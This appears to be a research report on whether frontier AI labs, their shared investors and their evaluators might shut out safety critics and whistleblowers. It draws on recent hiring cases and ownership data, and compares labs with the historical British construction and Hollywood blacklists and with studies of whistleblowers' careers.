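A lab takes the most risk when it hires someone who objected to something it also does. If a researcher complained that Lab A rushed its safety tests before a launch, and Lab B does the same, Lab B can expect the same complaint. If she objected to an unusual contract that only Lab A uses, Lab B has little to worry about and may even welcome the comparison. How she complained also matters. A researcher who went to her managers first and gave away no secrets is a smaller risk than one who sent internal documents to a journalist.

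A lab that is afraid of criticism has a reason to be choosier about people whose job is to look for problems, such as safety testers, than about people who make its chips run faster, because testers see the results that would embarrass it most. Junior staff are also vulnerable, because there are usually several other candidates almost as good, so even a slight worry can lead a lab to hire someone else.

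On the other hand, a safety critic can be more valuable to a rival than an equally skilled researcher with no history of complaints. Hiring her may help Lab B attract other safety researchers and convince outsiders that it takes safety seriously. She would also owe Lab B confidentiality and could raise her concerns internally, so she might criticize it less in public than if it had turned her away. It is therefore hard to predict whether a lab would hire a well-known critic, and the decision probably depends a lot on how confident the lab is in its own conduct.

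### Barret Zoph's departure from Thinking Machines

OpenAI hired Barret Zoph, the co-founder and technology chief of Thinking Machines, after the startup had reportedly fired him for unethical conduct. His case is a rare public test of whether one employer's accusation stops others from hiring the person accused.

Accounts of what happened in January 2026 conflict. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Zoph and two others asked Mira Murati, the chief executive, to give Zoph more power over decisions, and she asked why he had not been doing his job. She fired him two days later and told staff there were problems with his performance and conduct. The Journal's sources also said she had learned the previous summer of his relationship with a junior colleague, who did not report to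 him.

Other outlets reported different reasons. *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, a Decoder article that relies on The Information, reports that Murati's stated reasons were poor performance and talking to competitors. Gizmodo reports that sources close to the startup alleged to Wired that Zoph had shared confidential information with rivals.

Zoph said the company never told him he was being fired for performance or unethical conduct. He told the Journal that it fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company" and that any suggestion otherwise was "false and defamatory". On the day he was fired, OpenAI announced that it was hiring him. It also told its staff it did not share Murati's concerns. The public reporting does not establish who is right.

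Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz quit Thinking Machines by Slack message while Murati was still announcing Zoph's dismissal, and like Zoph, both went to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, that OpenAI saw a chance to damage the startup's fundraising, because investors don't like to see founders leave. The same person thought that money mattered most to the people who left. If the suggestion is right, OpenAI hired them partly to hurt a rival, a motive that Becker's argument leaves out.

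Zoph left OpenAI again in June, after five months. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) found no public explanation and cautioned that nobody had shown the earlier allegations to be the cause. In August he joined Google DeepMind as a vice president of research (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, 2026). A Google spokesman said he looked forward to Zoph bringing his expertise to the team behind Gemini, Google's main AI model (IT之家, *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发*, 2026).

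Two of the largest labs hired Zoph within eight months of a public accusation against him. This is strong evidence that an accusation from one lab does not automatically stop others from hiring the person, even when it is about ethics. But Zoph had advantages most people lack. He had worked at OpenAI before and spent six years at Google, so both companies could judge him from their own experience. He was also senior enough to be worth some risk, and the accusation came from a young startup that had few ways to punish OpenAI for ignoring it.

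Above all, Zoph was not a safety critic, so OpenAI and Google had no particular reason to fear that he would criticize them next. The allegation about confidential information comes closest to what a lab might hold against a critic, but either company may have looked into it and found nothing. A safety researcher of ordinary seniority, applying to a lab where nobody had worked with her, would be a much harder test.

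## Investors, partners and evaluators that connect the labs

A lab can do little by itself to make another lab reject an applicant. An investor who owns part of both labs might have more success, and such investors are now common. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) reports that at least 95 investors have put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about 41 percent of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors and 32 percent of Anthropic's roughly 300.

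### Who owns shares in more than one lab

Venture capital firms used to avoid backing direct competitors because they considered it a conflict of interest. Frontier AI changed this, partly because it costs so much. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion, while Facebook raised $2.4 billion before its 2012 IPO. Few large funds wanted to miss both companies. In WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*, one investor asked why anyone wouldn't want to own both Pepsi and Coke.

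The count of 95 investors overstates the strength of the ties, because some of them bought their shares from employees or earlier backers and may never have dealt with the labs. Madrona Ventures ended up with shares in both labs by accident, through a startup it had backed.

The large technology companies have closer ties, because they invest in labs, sell them computing power and employ AI researchers of their own. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Google owns DeepMind, holds a large stake in Anthropic and supplies it with chips. Two labs can depend on each other even without an investment. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would use the data centers of SpaceX, which had merged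 with xAI, a competing lab, in February.

The table lists some of the main investors. The percentages are from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

| Investor | Frontier labs | Board or voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Google | DeepMind (owner), Anthropic (13.4%) | Controls DeepMind; no general vote at Anthropic |
| Amazon | Anthropic (14.6%), OpenAI | No general vote at Anthropic |
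| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | Gave up an observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024; no general vote on the Anthropic shares it bought in November 2026 |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic | No general vote on the Anthropic shares it bought in November 2026 |
| Fidelity | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | No board seat reported |
| Sequoia, Altimeter, Coatue, Founders Fund | OpenAI, Anthropic | No board seat reported |
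| Spark Capital | Anthropic | A partner, Yasmin Razavi, joined the board after Spark led a 2023 funding round |

Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes the technology companies' stakes as hedges on their own AI work, and suspects that the companies avoid taking control only because it would "raise red flags". Siegler may be right about the motive, but without control, none of these companies can simply give Anthropic or OpenAI orders.

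### What Anthropic's flotation changes

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so the private sale gave those suppliers a larger financial interest in the company.

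Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its share sale, describes a special class of shares for its business partners that carries no vote except where the law requires one. A company belonging to the co-founders has 50.1 percent of the general vote, which fills three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four directors. Amazon and Google therefore can't use their shares to remove a director who wants to hire critics.

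Suppliers have more leverage through their contracts. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. The contracts cover when it can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, among other terms. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. It would be odd for a supplier to risk orders of this size over one researcher. Anthropic also expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, so it has less need to please any single backer than it did a year ago.

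The stock market listing should also reduce what investors hear in private. iTiger's *Capital Shows No Allegiance* notes that startups often share confidential business data with their direct investors. A listed American company generally can't give important information to only some shareholders unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential. But directors still hear about internal problems, and OpenAI is still private.

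The main change for employees is that their shares now have a market price. A researcher who is free to sell hers can live off the money for a while after a dispute. Being refused a job is then less frightening financially, though the money doesn't give her another way to do the same work.

### How an investor could cost Dana a job

If Dana complained only to her managers at Lab A, a shared investor would first have to hear about it. The investor could hear through a partner who sits on Lab A's board, or from an executive who mentions her while explaining why a team has lost people. Investors do receive confidential information about labs, but there is no public example of one receiving the name of an employee who complained.

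The investor would then need some influence at Lab B, and most have little. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026) notes that even Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq, all prominent backers of Anthropic, hold very small percentages of it. By contrast, when Facebook and Uber went public, each had a venture firm with about 11 percent of the company and a partner on the board. An investor told iTiger that people no longer "see much harm" in backing both Anthropic and OpenAI as long as the firm has no board seat. A lab about to raise money might still listen to a large fund that has no board seat.

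Next, the investor would have to use that influence to affect a single hire. This is the weakest part of the alleged process, and nobody has documented a case of it. Google's experience suggests that even a very large shareholder has little control over whom a lab hires. Google has a strong interest in keeping its own researchers, and its stake in Anthropic is close to the 15 percent limit that Fortune (2026) found in its contract. Yet a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. If Google couldn't or wouldn't use its position to stop that, it seems unlikely to use it against one critic.

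Finally, the conversation would have to stay secret. A phone call between two people who talk every week would be hard to discover, so the lack of evidence for this last step is only weak evidence against it. But Silicon Valley executives also expected their no-poach agreements to stay private, and they wrote emails about them.

A rough calculation with invented percentages shows why the number of influential investors matters. Suppose each shared investor has a 30 percent chance of hearing about Dana, a 20 percent chance of having enough influence at Lab B, and a 5 percent chance of using it against her. Each investor then has a 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.3 percent, chance of blocking her. If this applied to all 95 investors and they acted independently, the chance that at least one blocked her would be about 25 percent. If only five are close enough to the labs to matter, it is about 1.5 percent.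 The second case seems closer to the truth, since many of the 95 have small or indirect holdings.

### OpenAI's request to its investors

An investor can hurt a critic more easily if she starts her own company than if she applies to another lab, because it can refuse to fund her itself but would have to persuade the lab not to hire her. There is evidence that a lab has tried to influence investors' funding decisions, though apparently to hold back competitors rather than to punish critics.

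In October 2024, while raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI asked investors not to fund five other companies. Hu, Tong and Cai (2024), in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*, list Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity (a search startup) and Glean (which makes search tools for businesses). The request was not legally binding and did not apply to past investments. Investors often expect to avoid funding direct competitors of companies they own, but it was unusual for a company to give them a list of names.

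Competition explains the whole list, since all five companies competed with OpenAI or seemed likely to. A grudge would explain only some of the names. Most of the five had a founder who had worked at OpenAI or helped to start it, and Ilya Sutskever, who started Safe Superintelligence, had voted as a board member in 2023 to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But OpenAI had no known dispute with Perplexity or Glean.

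The request did not work for long. In February 2026 at least a dozen direct investors in OpenAI, including Founders Fund, Iconiq, Insight Partners and Sequoia, joined a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, according to Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026). Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, was also preparing to invest. Not all of these investors necessarily broke a promise. Sequoia, for example, first invested in OpenAI in 2021, and some funds may never have agreed to the request.

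Safe Superintelligence raised another $2 billion in 2025. If OpenAI could not keep its own investors away from its largest competitor, investors would probably also ignore an unwritten request to avoid a critic's startup, at least if the startup looked profitable. A critic who wants to start a small safety company with modest prospects is easier to turn away, because an investor gives up little.

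### Research on shared shareholders

Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold shares in competing companies. Companies may compete less if their owners also lose money when a competitor does badly. Most research on common ownership concerns large funds that own shares in nearly every listed company. Anthropic's flotation makes this research more relevant to the labs, because such funds can now buy its shares alongside those of Google, Microsoft and Meta.

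The best-known study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, compared airline ticket prices on the same routes as the airlines' shareholders changed. It estimated that common ownership had raised prices by 3 to 7 percent. To test whether common ownership caused the increase, the study also examined the merger of two large fund managers, which changed the airlines' ownership for reasons that had little to do with any route.

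Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The earlier study's measure of common ownership combines the airlines' ownership with their market shares on each route. Dennis and colleagues found that the link with prices came from the market shares, which prices can affect, not from the ownership. This is a serious problem for the airline result, but it doesn't rule out an effect in other industries.

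Skeptics also ask how a fund with 5 percent of an airline would get it to raise a particular fare. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), by Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz, offers an answer that doesn't require the fund to contact the airline. In industries with more common ownership, top managers' pay depends less on their own company's performance, so they have less reason to compete hard.

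Work on labor markets is newer. *Common Ownership in Labor Markets*, by Azar, Yue Qiu and Aaron Sojourner, found that pay tended to be lower where local employers had more shareholders in common. Labs bidding less for everyone would fit this finding, but that is very different from several labs avoiding one person.

Common ownership could in theory help a boycott, because a shared owner benefits when employees at any of its labs are afraid to complain. Suppose turning Dana away costs Lab B $1 million, because the next candidate is slightly worse, but saves Labs A, B and C $400,000 each by scaring other researchers out of complaining. Lab B would lose $600,000 overall, so it would refuse her only if it valued each dollar saved by the other two labs at more than 75 cents.

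Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson calculated in *Common Ownership in America* (2021) that if managers served shareholders in proportion to their holdings, the average large American company in 2017 would have valued a dollar of a competitor's profit at about 70 cents of its own. Nobody has shown that managers do this. The figure should be much lower at Anthropic, where the largest corporate shareholders can't vote on general matters and the founders can outvote all the other voting shareholders.

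The shared owner would also gain very little. The three labs together save $1.2 million and lose $1 million, a net gain of $200,000. An investor with 1 percent of each lab would make $2,000, and one with 15 percent would make $30,000, which would hardly justify an awkward conversation or the risk of a lawsuit.

### Nonprofits and evaluators as employers

A safety researcher whom the labs won't hire can look for work at a nonprofit or an organization that tests models, but these employers may themselves need to be on good terms with the labs.

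METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is now working inside two competing labs. In October 2026 Anthropic started giving six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with its own scope.

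This access is valuable because outsiders see much less. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, could draw on five passages omitted from the public version of Anthropic's risk report. An evaluator that loses such access can't check what a lab does before a launch, though it can still test released models.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. The disclosure suggests that a lab's opinion of someone could reach METR through informal conversation.

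The agreements contain real protections. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

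These terms protect METR's findings much better than they protect someone who applies to work there. Suppose an evaluator values its access to Lab A at $10 million and thinks that hiring Dana would raise the chance of losing it by 2 percentage points. The expected cost is $200,000, which could lead the evaluator to reject her if the decision is close. This could happen without Lab A saying anything, and Lab A might not even object to her, because the evaluator is only guessing how it would react.

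An evaluator could still hire Dana and assign her to a different lab. That is a normal way to handle a conflict of interest, and it would address Lab A's legitimate worry about giving confidential material to someone in a dispute with it. Lab A would also find it awkward to end a partnership it had announced, especially if the evaluator could explain why it ended. And Dana knows how a lab can skip tests without outsiders noticing, which an evaluator needs to learn.

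No public evidence shows that METR, Apollo Research or any other evaluator has rejected someone for criticizing a lab. The agreements are only weeks old, so there has been little time for a case to arise.

Other nonprofits need no access, because they work on policy, campaign or study released models. Some of their money comes from people who invested in labs, but this doesn't always make them cautious. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

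### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a critic whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, did very well with investors. That June he published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*, and then started an investment fund with the same name. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who by then were helping to lead AI work at Meta.

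This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that a dispute with one lab cuts a person off from funding across the whole industry. At least some very well-connected investors either didn't care about Aschenbrenner's dismissal or took his side.

It is much weaker evidence of whether a lab would hire him. The fund mostly trades shares in listed companies, so he can run it without a lab's models, computing power or a job offer. His message also suited investors. The essays criticized the labs' security, but they also predicted that AI would advance extremely fast and require enormous spending on chips and electricity, which is a reason to buy shares. A researcher who argues that labs should slow down would find it harder to attract investors.

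Aschenbrenner also knew wealthy people and had a large audience when he started raising money, while Dana has neither. The publicly known cases also reflect a selection effect. Newspapers report on a former researcher who raises a billion dollars, but if ten others asked the same investors for $2 million and never got a reply, the press would probably not report it.

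## Documented blacklists and whistleblowers' careers in other industries

From 1993 to 2009, a small British office called the Consulting Association checked the names of job applicants against a blacklist for building companies. Investigators seized the blacklist, so the evidence covers thousands of workers whom no newspaper had written about.

### How the Consulting Association worked

The files predate the association. After a national strike in the early 1970s, construction companies began using the Economic League to pool information about workers they considered disruptive. Since 1919, the league had opposed what its members saw as subversion. When it closed in 1993, many of the companies carried on under a new name, according to the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), an interim report by British MPs.

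Ian Kerr, who had worked for the league since 1969, ran the new association. Sir Robert McAlpine, a large building company, lent it £10,000 to buy the files and paid another £10,000 toward its start-up costs. A McAlpine director became the association's first chairman.

Over the years, 43 companies or divisions subscribed. They paid an annual fee, at first £3,500, plus between £1 and £2.20 for every name they checked, and supplied information for the files. McAlpine spent more than £150,000 from 1996 to 2009. Skanska and the businesses it had taken over spent more than £200,000. Skanska estimated from its invoices that it had checked about 66,000 names.

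A company hiring for a site faxed Kerr a list of names, and he looked them up in a card index. Usually he phoned the personnel department and said "all clear". If he had a card on someone, he said "all clear" except for that name and ended the call. He then phoned the company's main contact, normally a personnel director, and passed on the information on the card without advising what to do. The clerk who had sent the fax never learned what was on the card, and nobody kept the day's lists of names.

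The files covered 3,213 workers, according to the UK Parliament. Each worker's card gave their name, national insurance number, trade and comments from employers. Many comments were about union activity or left-wing politics, but some were about safety. According to extracts that the Scottish Affairs Committee published, one worker "showed signs of militancy over safety", and another had simply raised health and safety issues with the site manager. Several cards noted that a union had said no to the person. Other entries were gossip, such as a remark about the marriages of one man's girlfriend. The association also listed at least 500 people mainly because they had worked on an extension of the London Underground during a dispute there.

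The cards show the kind of pattern that Dana, the invented researcher who complained about Lab A, could only guess at. One card recorded that seven companies had not employed the same man between 2001 and 2008. Another man asked a project manager he was friends with why a company had not hired him, and learned that he had failed its "security processing". The project manager called him one of the best workers on the site.

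Some companies hired people despite their cards. Kerr told the MPs that a company might decide the information was too old or too minor, or that the manager who had supplied it was too harsh. He argued that the service was therefore not a blacklist. The committee called this "evasive wordplay", and that seems right, because several employers refused people work over their past conduct, even if others sometimes hired them.

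These exceptions also help explain why the system lasted for 16 years. The Consulting Association did not need to punish members who hired workers named in its files, because it sold information that each company used in its own interest. If McAlpine hired a man whom Balfour Beatty had turned away, Balfour Beatty lost nothing and still had a use for the files.

The companies wanted to avoid disputes, which could delay a project and trigger contract penalties. An executive at Balfour Beatty told the MPs that unlawful acts on its sites had caused "huge amounts of disruption". Checks were cheap by comparison. If one applicant in 500 had a card, for example, a company would spend at most £1,100 to find one.

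### The raid and its aftermath

Alan Wainwright, a manager at a Balfour Beatty subsidiary, wrote to its head office in 2005 alleging that it was blacklisting workers. He resigned the next year and lost a case against the company at an employment tribunal. He told MPs that his complaint had put him on a blacklist too, and that he could not find work.

A Guardian article in June 2008 alerted the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The regulator traced the association to Droitwich, in the English Midlands, and searched its office in February 2009. Investigators took the card index but left at least 90 percent of the papers because their warrant covered only the construction blacklist. Kerr later destroyed other files, including some on environmental activists.

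The penalties were light. Kerr pleaded guilty to data protection offences and received a £5,000 fine, which McAlpine paid. The regulator ordered 14 companies to stop using the files. Skanska and Balfour Beatty accepted that they had done wrong, but neither held any employee responsible. Eight companies later set up a compensation scheme, which MPs criticized as an attempt to limit damage to the companies' finances and reputations, according to The Herald. Workers also sued in the High Court, and the companies settled in 2016.

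After the raid, the regulator invited anyone who suspected they were on the list to get in touch. About 2,400 people phoned, of whom 620 were possible matches and 198 were positively identified. Those 198 were 8 percent of the callers, so many people who suspected they were on the list probably weren't, although incomplete records may have hidden some matches. They were also only about 6 percent of the people on the list, most of whom had not come forward.

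The case weakens the argument that a blacklist in AI would soon leak because too many people would know about it. More than 40 companies used Kerr's service. It lasted for years, partly because only two or three people at each company usually dealt with him. Even after Wainwright complained, nearly four years passed before anyone seized the files.

### The Hollywood blacklist

Other people published the names on Hollywood's blacklist, so the studios didn't need a secret office. In 1947 the House Un-American Activities Committee, part of the US Congress, began questioning film workers about communism. Ten of them refused on constitutional grounds to discuss their politics, and the whole industry then refused to employ them, as Richard Schwartz describes. The main producers' associations announced the policy that November.

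There was never one official list. According to Bunk, a history website, studio bosses took names from the committee's transcripts, from a list of more than 300 people compiled by the American Legion, a veterans' organization, and from *Red Channels*, a private company's pamphlet that named 151 people. The only way to clear one's name was to appear before the committee, apologize, praise its work and name other people.

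An accusation had no legal force, so its effect depended entirely on employers. Tan and Wang (2024), in *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, compared 119 accused actors with 953 of their former costars, matched by sex, age, experience and Oscar nominations. Before 1950, the two groups' careers followed almost the same path. From 1950 to 1954, the accused actors appeared in about one fewer film or television title a year than their costars. The gap reached about two titles in 1954 and closed by 1957, after public opinion had turned against Senator Joseph McCarthy, the best-known anti-communist.

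People who had publicly opposed the committee in the 1940s were 27 to 32 percentage points more likely to be accused than others in the industry with similar records. Cooperating helped a great deal, and for actors who gave the committee names, the loss of work was no longer statistically significant after a year.

Employers probably boycotted accused artists because they feared a backlash, not because audiences stayed away. Films with accused artists that came out around the time of the accusations did not earn less at the box office. Actors lost work mainly in television, where sponsors paid for the programs and wanted to offend nobody. One grocer threatened to boycott the products of companies that sponsored programs with accused performers. Similarly, a lab might turn Dana away because it expects its partners to object.

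### Harm to people who were never listed

Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied whether the Hollywood blacklist also harmed artists who were not on it. They followed people who worked on American feature films from 1945 to 1960 and examined how each artist's employment changed after the industry blacklisted someone the artist had worked with. Because the two had worked together before the blacklisting, the artist could not have known that the connection would later look suspicious.

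According to Stanford GSB (2010), where Rao teaches, a single past connection of this kind reduced an artist's chance of finding work by 13 percent, for example from 60 percent to about 52. The reduction was larger, about 20 percent, for actors who had worked with a writer the industry later blacklisted. Fame did not reliably protect artists. The reduction was 16 percent for those who had appeared in one of the ten biggest films, 10 percent for similar artists in less successful films, and 9 percent for Oscar winners.

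Some of the lost work may have had little to do with stigma. Tan and Wang found that Hollywood made far fewer politically progressive films in the 1950s, and that accused writers had tended to work on such films. An actor who specialized in progressive films might have lost work even if nobody cared that she had worked with accused writers.

Tan and Wang also tested for harm by association and found little sign of it. They reasoned that such harm should be greater for costars who had worked with an accused actor several times than for those who had done so once, but found no such difference. But if a single connection does all the damage, as Pontikes and her coauthors found, both groups would suffer equally and the test would miss it. The two studies also differed in what they measured, since Tan and Wang counted television as well as film. Some harm by association seems likely, but its size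 is uncertain.

Negro, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that a fading stigma can last longer for the targets' associates than for the targets themselves. One possible reason is that associates who were never on a list have no accusation to answer, which makes it harder to clear their names.

If frontier AI worked the same way, Dana's complaint could hurt people who had merely been on her team. They would then have a reason to avoid working with likely critics. No study has looked for this effect among AI researchers.

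### Whistleblowers in industries without a known list

Most whistleblowers never find out whether a blacklist exists. Research on them usually measures what their original employer did, which can't reveal blacklisting. Studies that could reveal it, by measuring how whistleblowers fared with their next employer, are less common.

The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe surveyed 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. Among the whistleblowers, 69 percent of those who reported internally and 84 percent of those who went outside said that their employer had fired them or forced them to resign or retire. The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for technology employees considering speaking out, gives the same 69 percent for lost jobs and 64 percent for blacklisting, so both figures probably come from this research. *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply*, a law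 journal article, cites a comment on a study in which two-thirds of internal whistleblowers had been blacklisted, which may well be the same finding as the 64 percent.

These figures are probably too high for whistleblowers in general. India Environment Portal's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* (2005), an interview with Rothschild, explains that the sample came from people who had phoned a support service after reading about it in a magazine. Someone whose employer thanked them and fixed the problem would have had little reason to call. People also usually can't know whether they are on a blacklist, as the calls to the British regulator showed, so the 64 percent is better evidence of how many believed that employers were shutting them out.

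Reporting outside the company may not explain the gap between 69 and 84 percent either, because people often report internally first and go outside only after their employer has ignored or punished them. In the cases Beri and Baker studied, half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually reported externally.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how fraud at large American companies comes to light. Of the 17 employee whistleblowers in their sample, 14 (82 percent) were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly, according to *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021). With so few people, one different outcome would have changed the figure by 6 percentage points. The figure also includes people who kept their jobs, and it covers only what happened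 at the old employer, not whether other companies would hire them.

Aaron Kesselheim and his coauthors studied 26 people who had exposed wrongdoing by drug companies and sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that rewards people who reveal fraud against the government. Beri and Baker note that half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. These problems are serious even for someone who finds another job, and they could make interviews harder.

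### Following whistleblowers to their next jobs

Dey and colleagues used the same law to build a much larger sample, covering more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. It includes unsuccessful and little-known cases, so it depends far less on which cases became famous. They identified about 1,600 employee whistleblowers from court records and traced up to 1,168 of them through public records.

In their lawsuits, more than a third of the whistleblowers said they were fired, about 16 percent said they were harassed and about 6 percent said they were demoted. Only 21 percent reported no retaliation. These are one side's allegations, but they are consistent with the older studies, which found that whistleblowers are often treated worse at the old employer after they report.

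The whistleblowers' later careers looked better. Dey and colleagues found profiles for 89 of them on a professional networking site. On average, they found new work within about a year. Of the 89, 52 percent moved to a job at least as good as the old one, 10 percent moved to a worse one, and 21 percent became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58 percent had a job at least as good as the one they had lost. But people with successful careers are probably more likely to keep a public profile, so these percentages may be too favorable.

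By then, 42 percent of the whistleblowers worked in a different industry. This could be a sign of blacklisting, but the researchers did not report how many of the whistleblowers' former colleagues had also changed industries. Changing industries may matter little to an accountant, but it could be the main harm to a safety researcher who needs access to a lab's models.

Dey and colleagues compared each whistleblower's income with that of a coworker of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar position. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower, or roughly $5,500 to $6,500 a year. This comparison is much better than a simple count of bad outcomes, because some people would have lost income anyway. It is still imprecise because the income data were neighborhood medians, so a whistleblower who took a large pay cut but stayed in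 the same house would show no loss.

The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. Critics of AI labs usually can't count on a similar reward, because most of their concerns don't involve fraud against the government. The researchers' later summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, adds that the losses fell mainly on ordinary employees, and that middle and senior managers did not seem to lose much. Losses may follow the same pattern in AI.

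### Thirty famous cases

Beri and Baker picked 30 whistleblowers at random from two public lists of notable cases, one by the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, and one on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work.

Researchers found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowing cases they studied. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43 to 57 percent, made little or no difference in 23 to 40 percent, and helped in 17 to 30 percent. Employers unfairly dismissed 20 to 30 percent of the whistleblowers.

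The figures are ranges because the sources did not always show what had happened. There was clear evidence of career harm in 13 of the 30 cases (43 percent). Harm was possible but unclear in another four, and counting them all would bring the total to 17 (57 percent). The ranges account for this missing information but not for sampling error. Another random sample of 30 names from the same lists could easily give a figure for career harm 10 or 15 percentage points higher or lower.

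Choosing famous cases can distort the results much more. Suppose whistleblowing harms the careers of 300 out of 1,000 people, and 3 percent of those 300 become famous, because a dismissal makes a good story, compared with 1 percent of the other 700. Nine famous whistleblowers would then have damaged careers and seven would not. That is 56 percent of the famous whistleblowers, compared with 30 percent of all whistleblowers.

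Fame can also skew the figures the other way. Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a Californian energy company, received $2.5 million and built a career as a clean-water activist. An unknown engineer who reports a faulty valve is unlikely to gain a new career by doing so. Beri and Baker also acknowledge that their sample includes only people whose reports had some success, which excludes those who were not believed.

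Their results fit those of Dey and colleagues fairly well. Retaliation by the old employer is common, but long-term career damage is less common, and a substantial minority of whistleblowers suffer little or none. None of this research measures how often several employers refuse the same whistleblower. The closest figure is the 64 percent who believed this had happened to them.

### Comparing these industries with frontier AI

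Several features helped the British and Hollywood blacklists to last, and frontier AI has only some of them.

| Feature | British construction | Hollywood | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central record | Kerr's card index | Published names and hearing transcripts | Unknown; no public evidence of one |
| Replaceable workers | Present for most jobs | Present for most roles, less so for stars | Present for many junior and policy jobs, mostly absent for top researchers |
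| Cheap checks | Present, at £2.20 or less a name | Present, since the names were in print | Present |
| Outside political pressure | No clear sign of it | Strong, from Congress, veterans and sponsors | Absent, as far as is publicly known |

No central record is known to exist in AI, which is somewhat reassuring, but the Consulting Association operated for longer than most frontier labs have existed before it was exposed. Labs also have less need for such a record than construction firms did. Skanska had more than 90,000 people working on its sites in 2008, many of them for short periods, and its managers could not have asked around about each one. A lab can look into each researcher it interviews, so a shared record would mainly help it identify people who had complained only to their managers.

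Construction companies could usually fill a listed worker's place at once. Kerr gave the example of a company with 50 applicants for 20 jobs, which could reject one listed man and still have plenty to choose from. A lab loses far more when it turns away one of the few people who can lead the training of a large model.

The Hollywood blacklist is a reason not to rely on this too much. Actors with long careers or Oscar nominations were more likely than others to be accused, and studios and sponsors gave up experienced performers because they were frightened by pressure from Congress and threats of boycotts. But there is no sign that politicians or customers are demanding that AI labs reject safety critics, and some members of Congress want to protect them, as the AI whistleblower bill shows.

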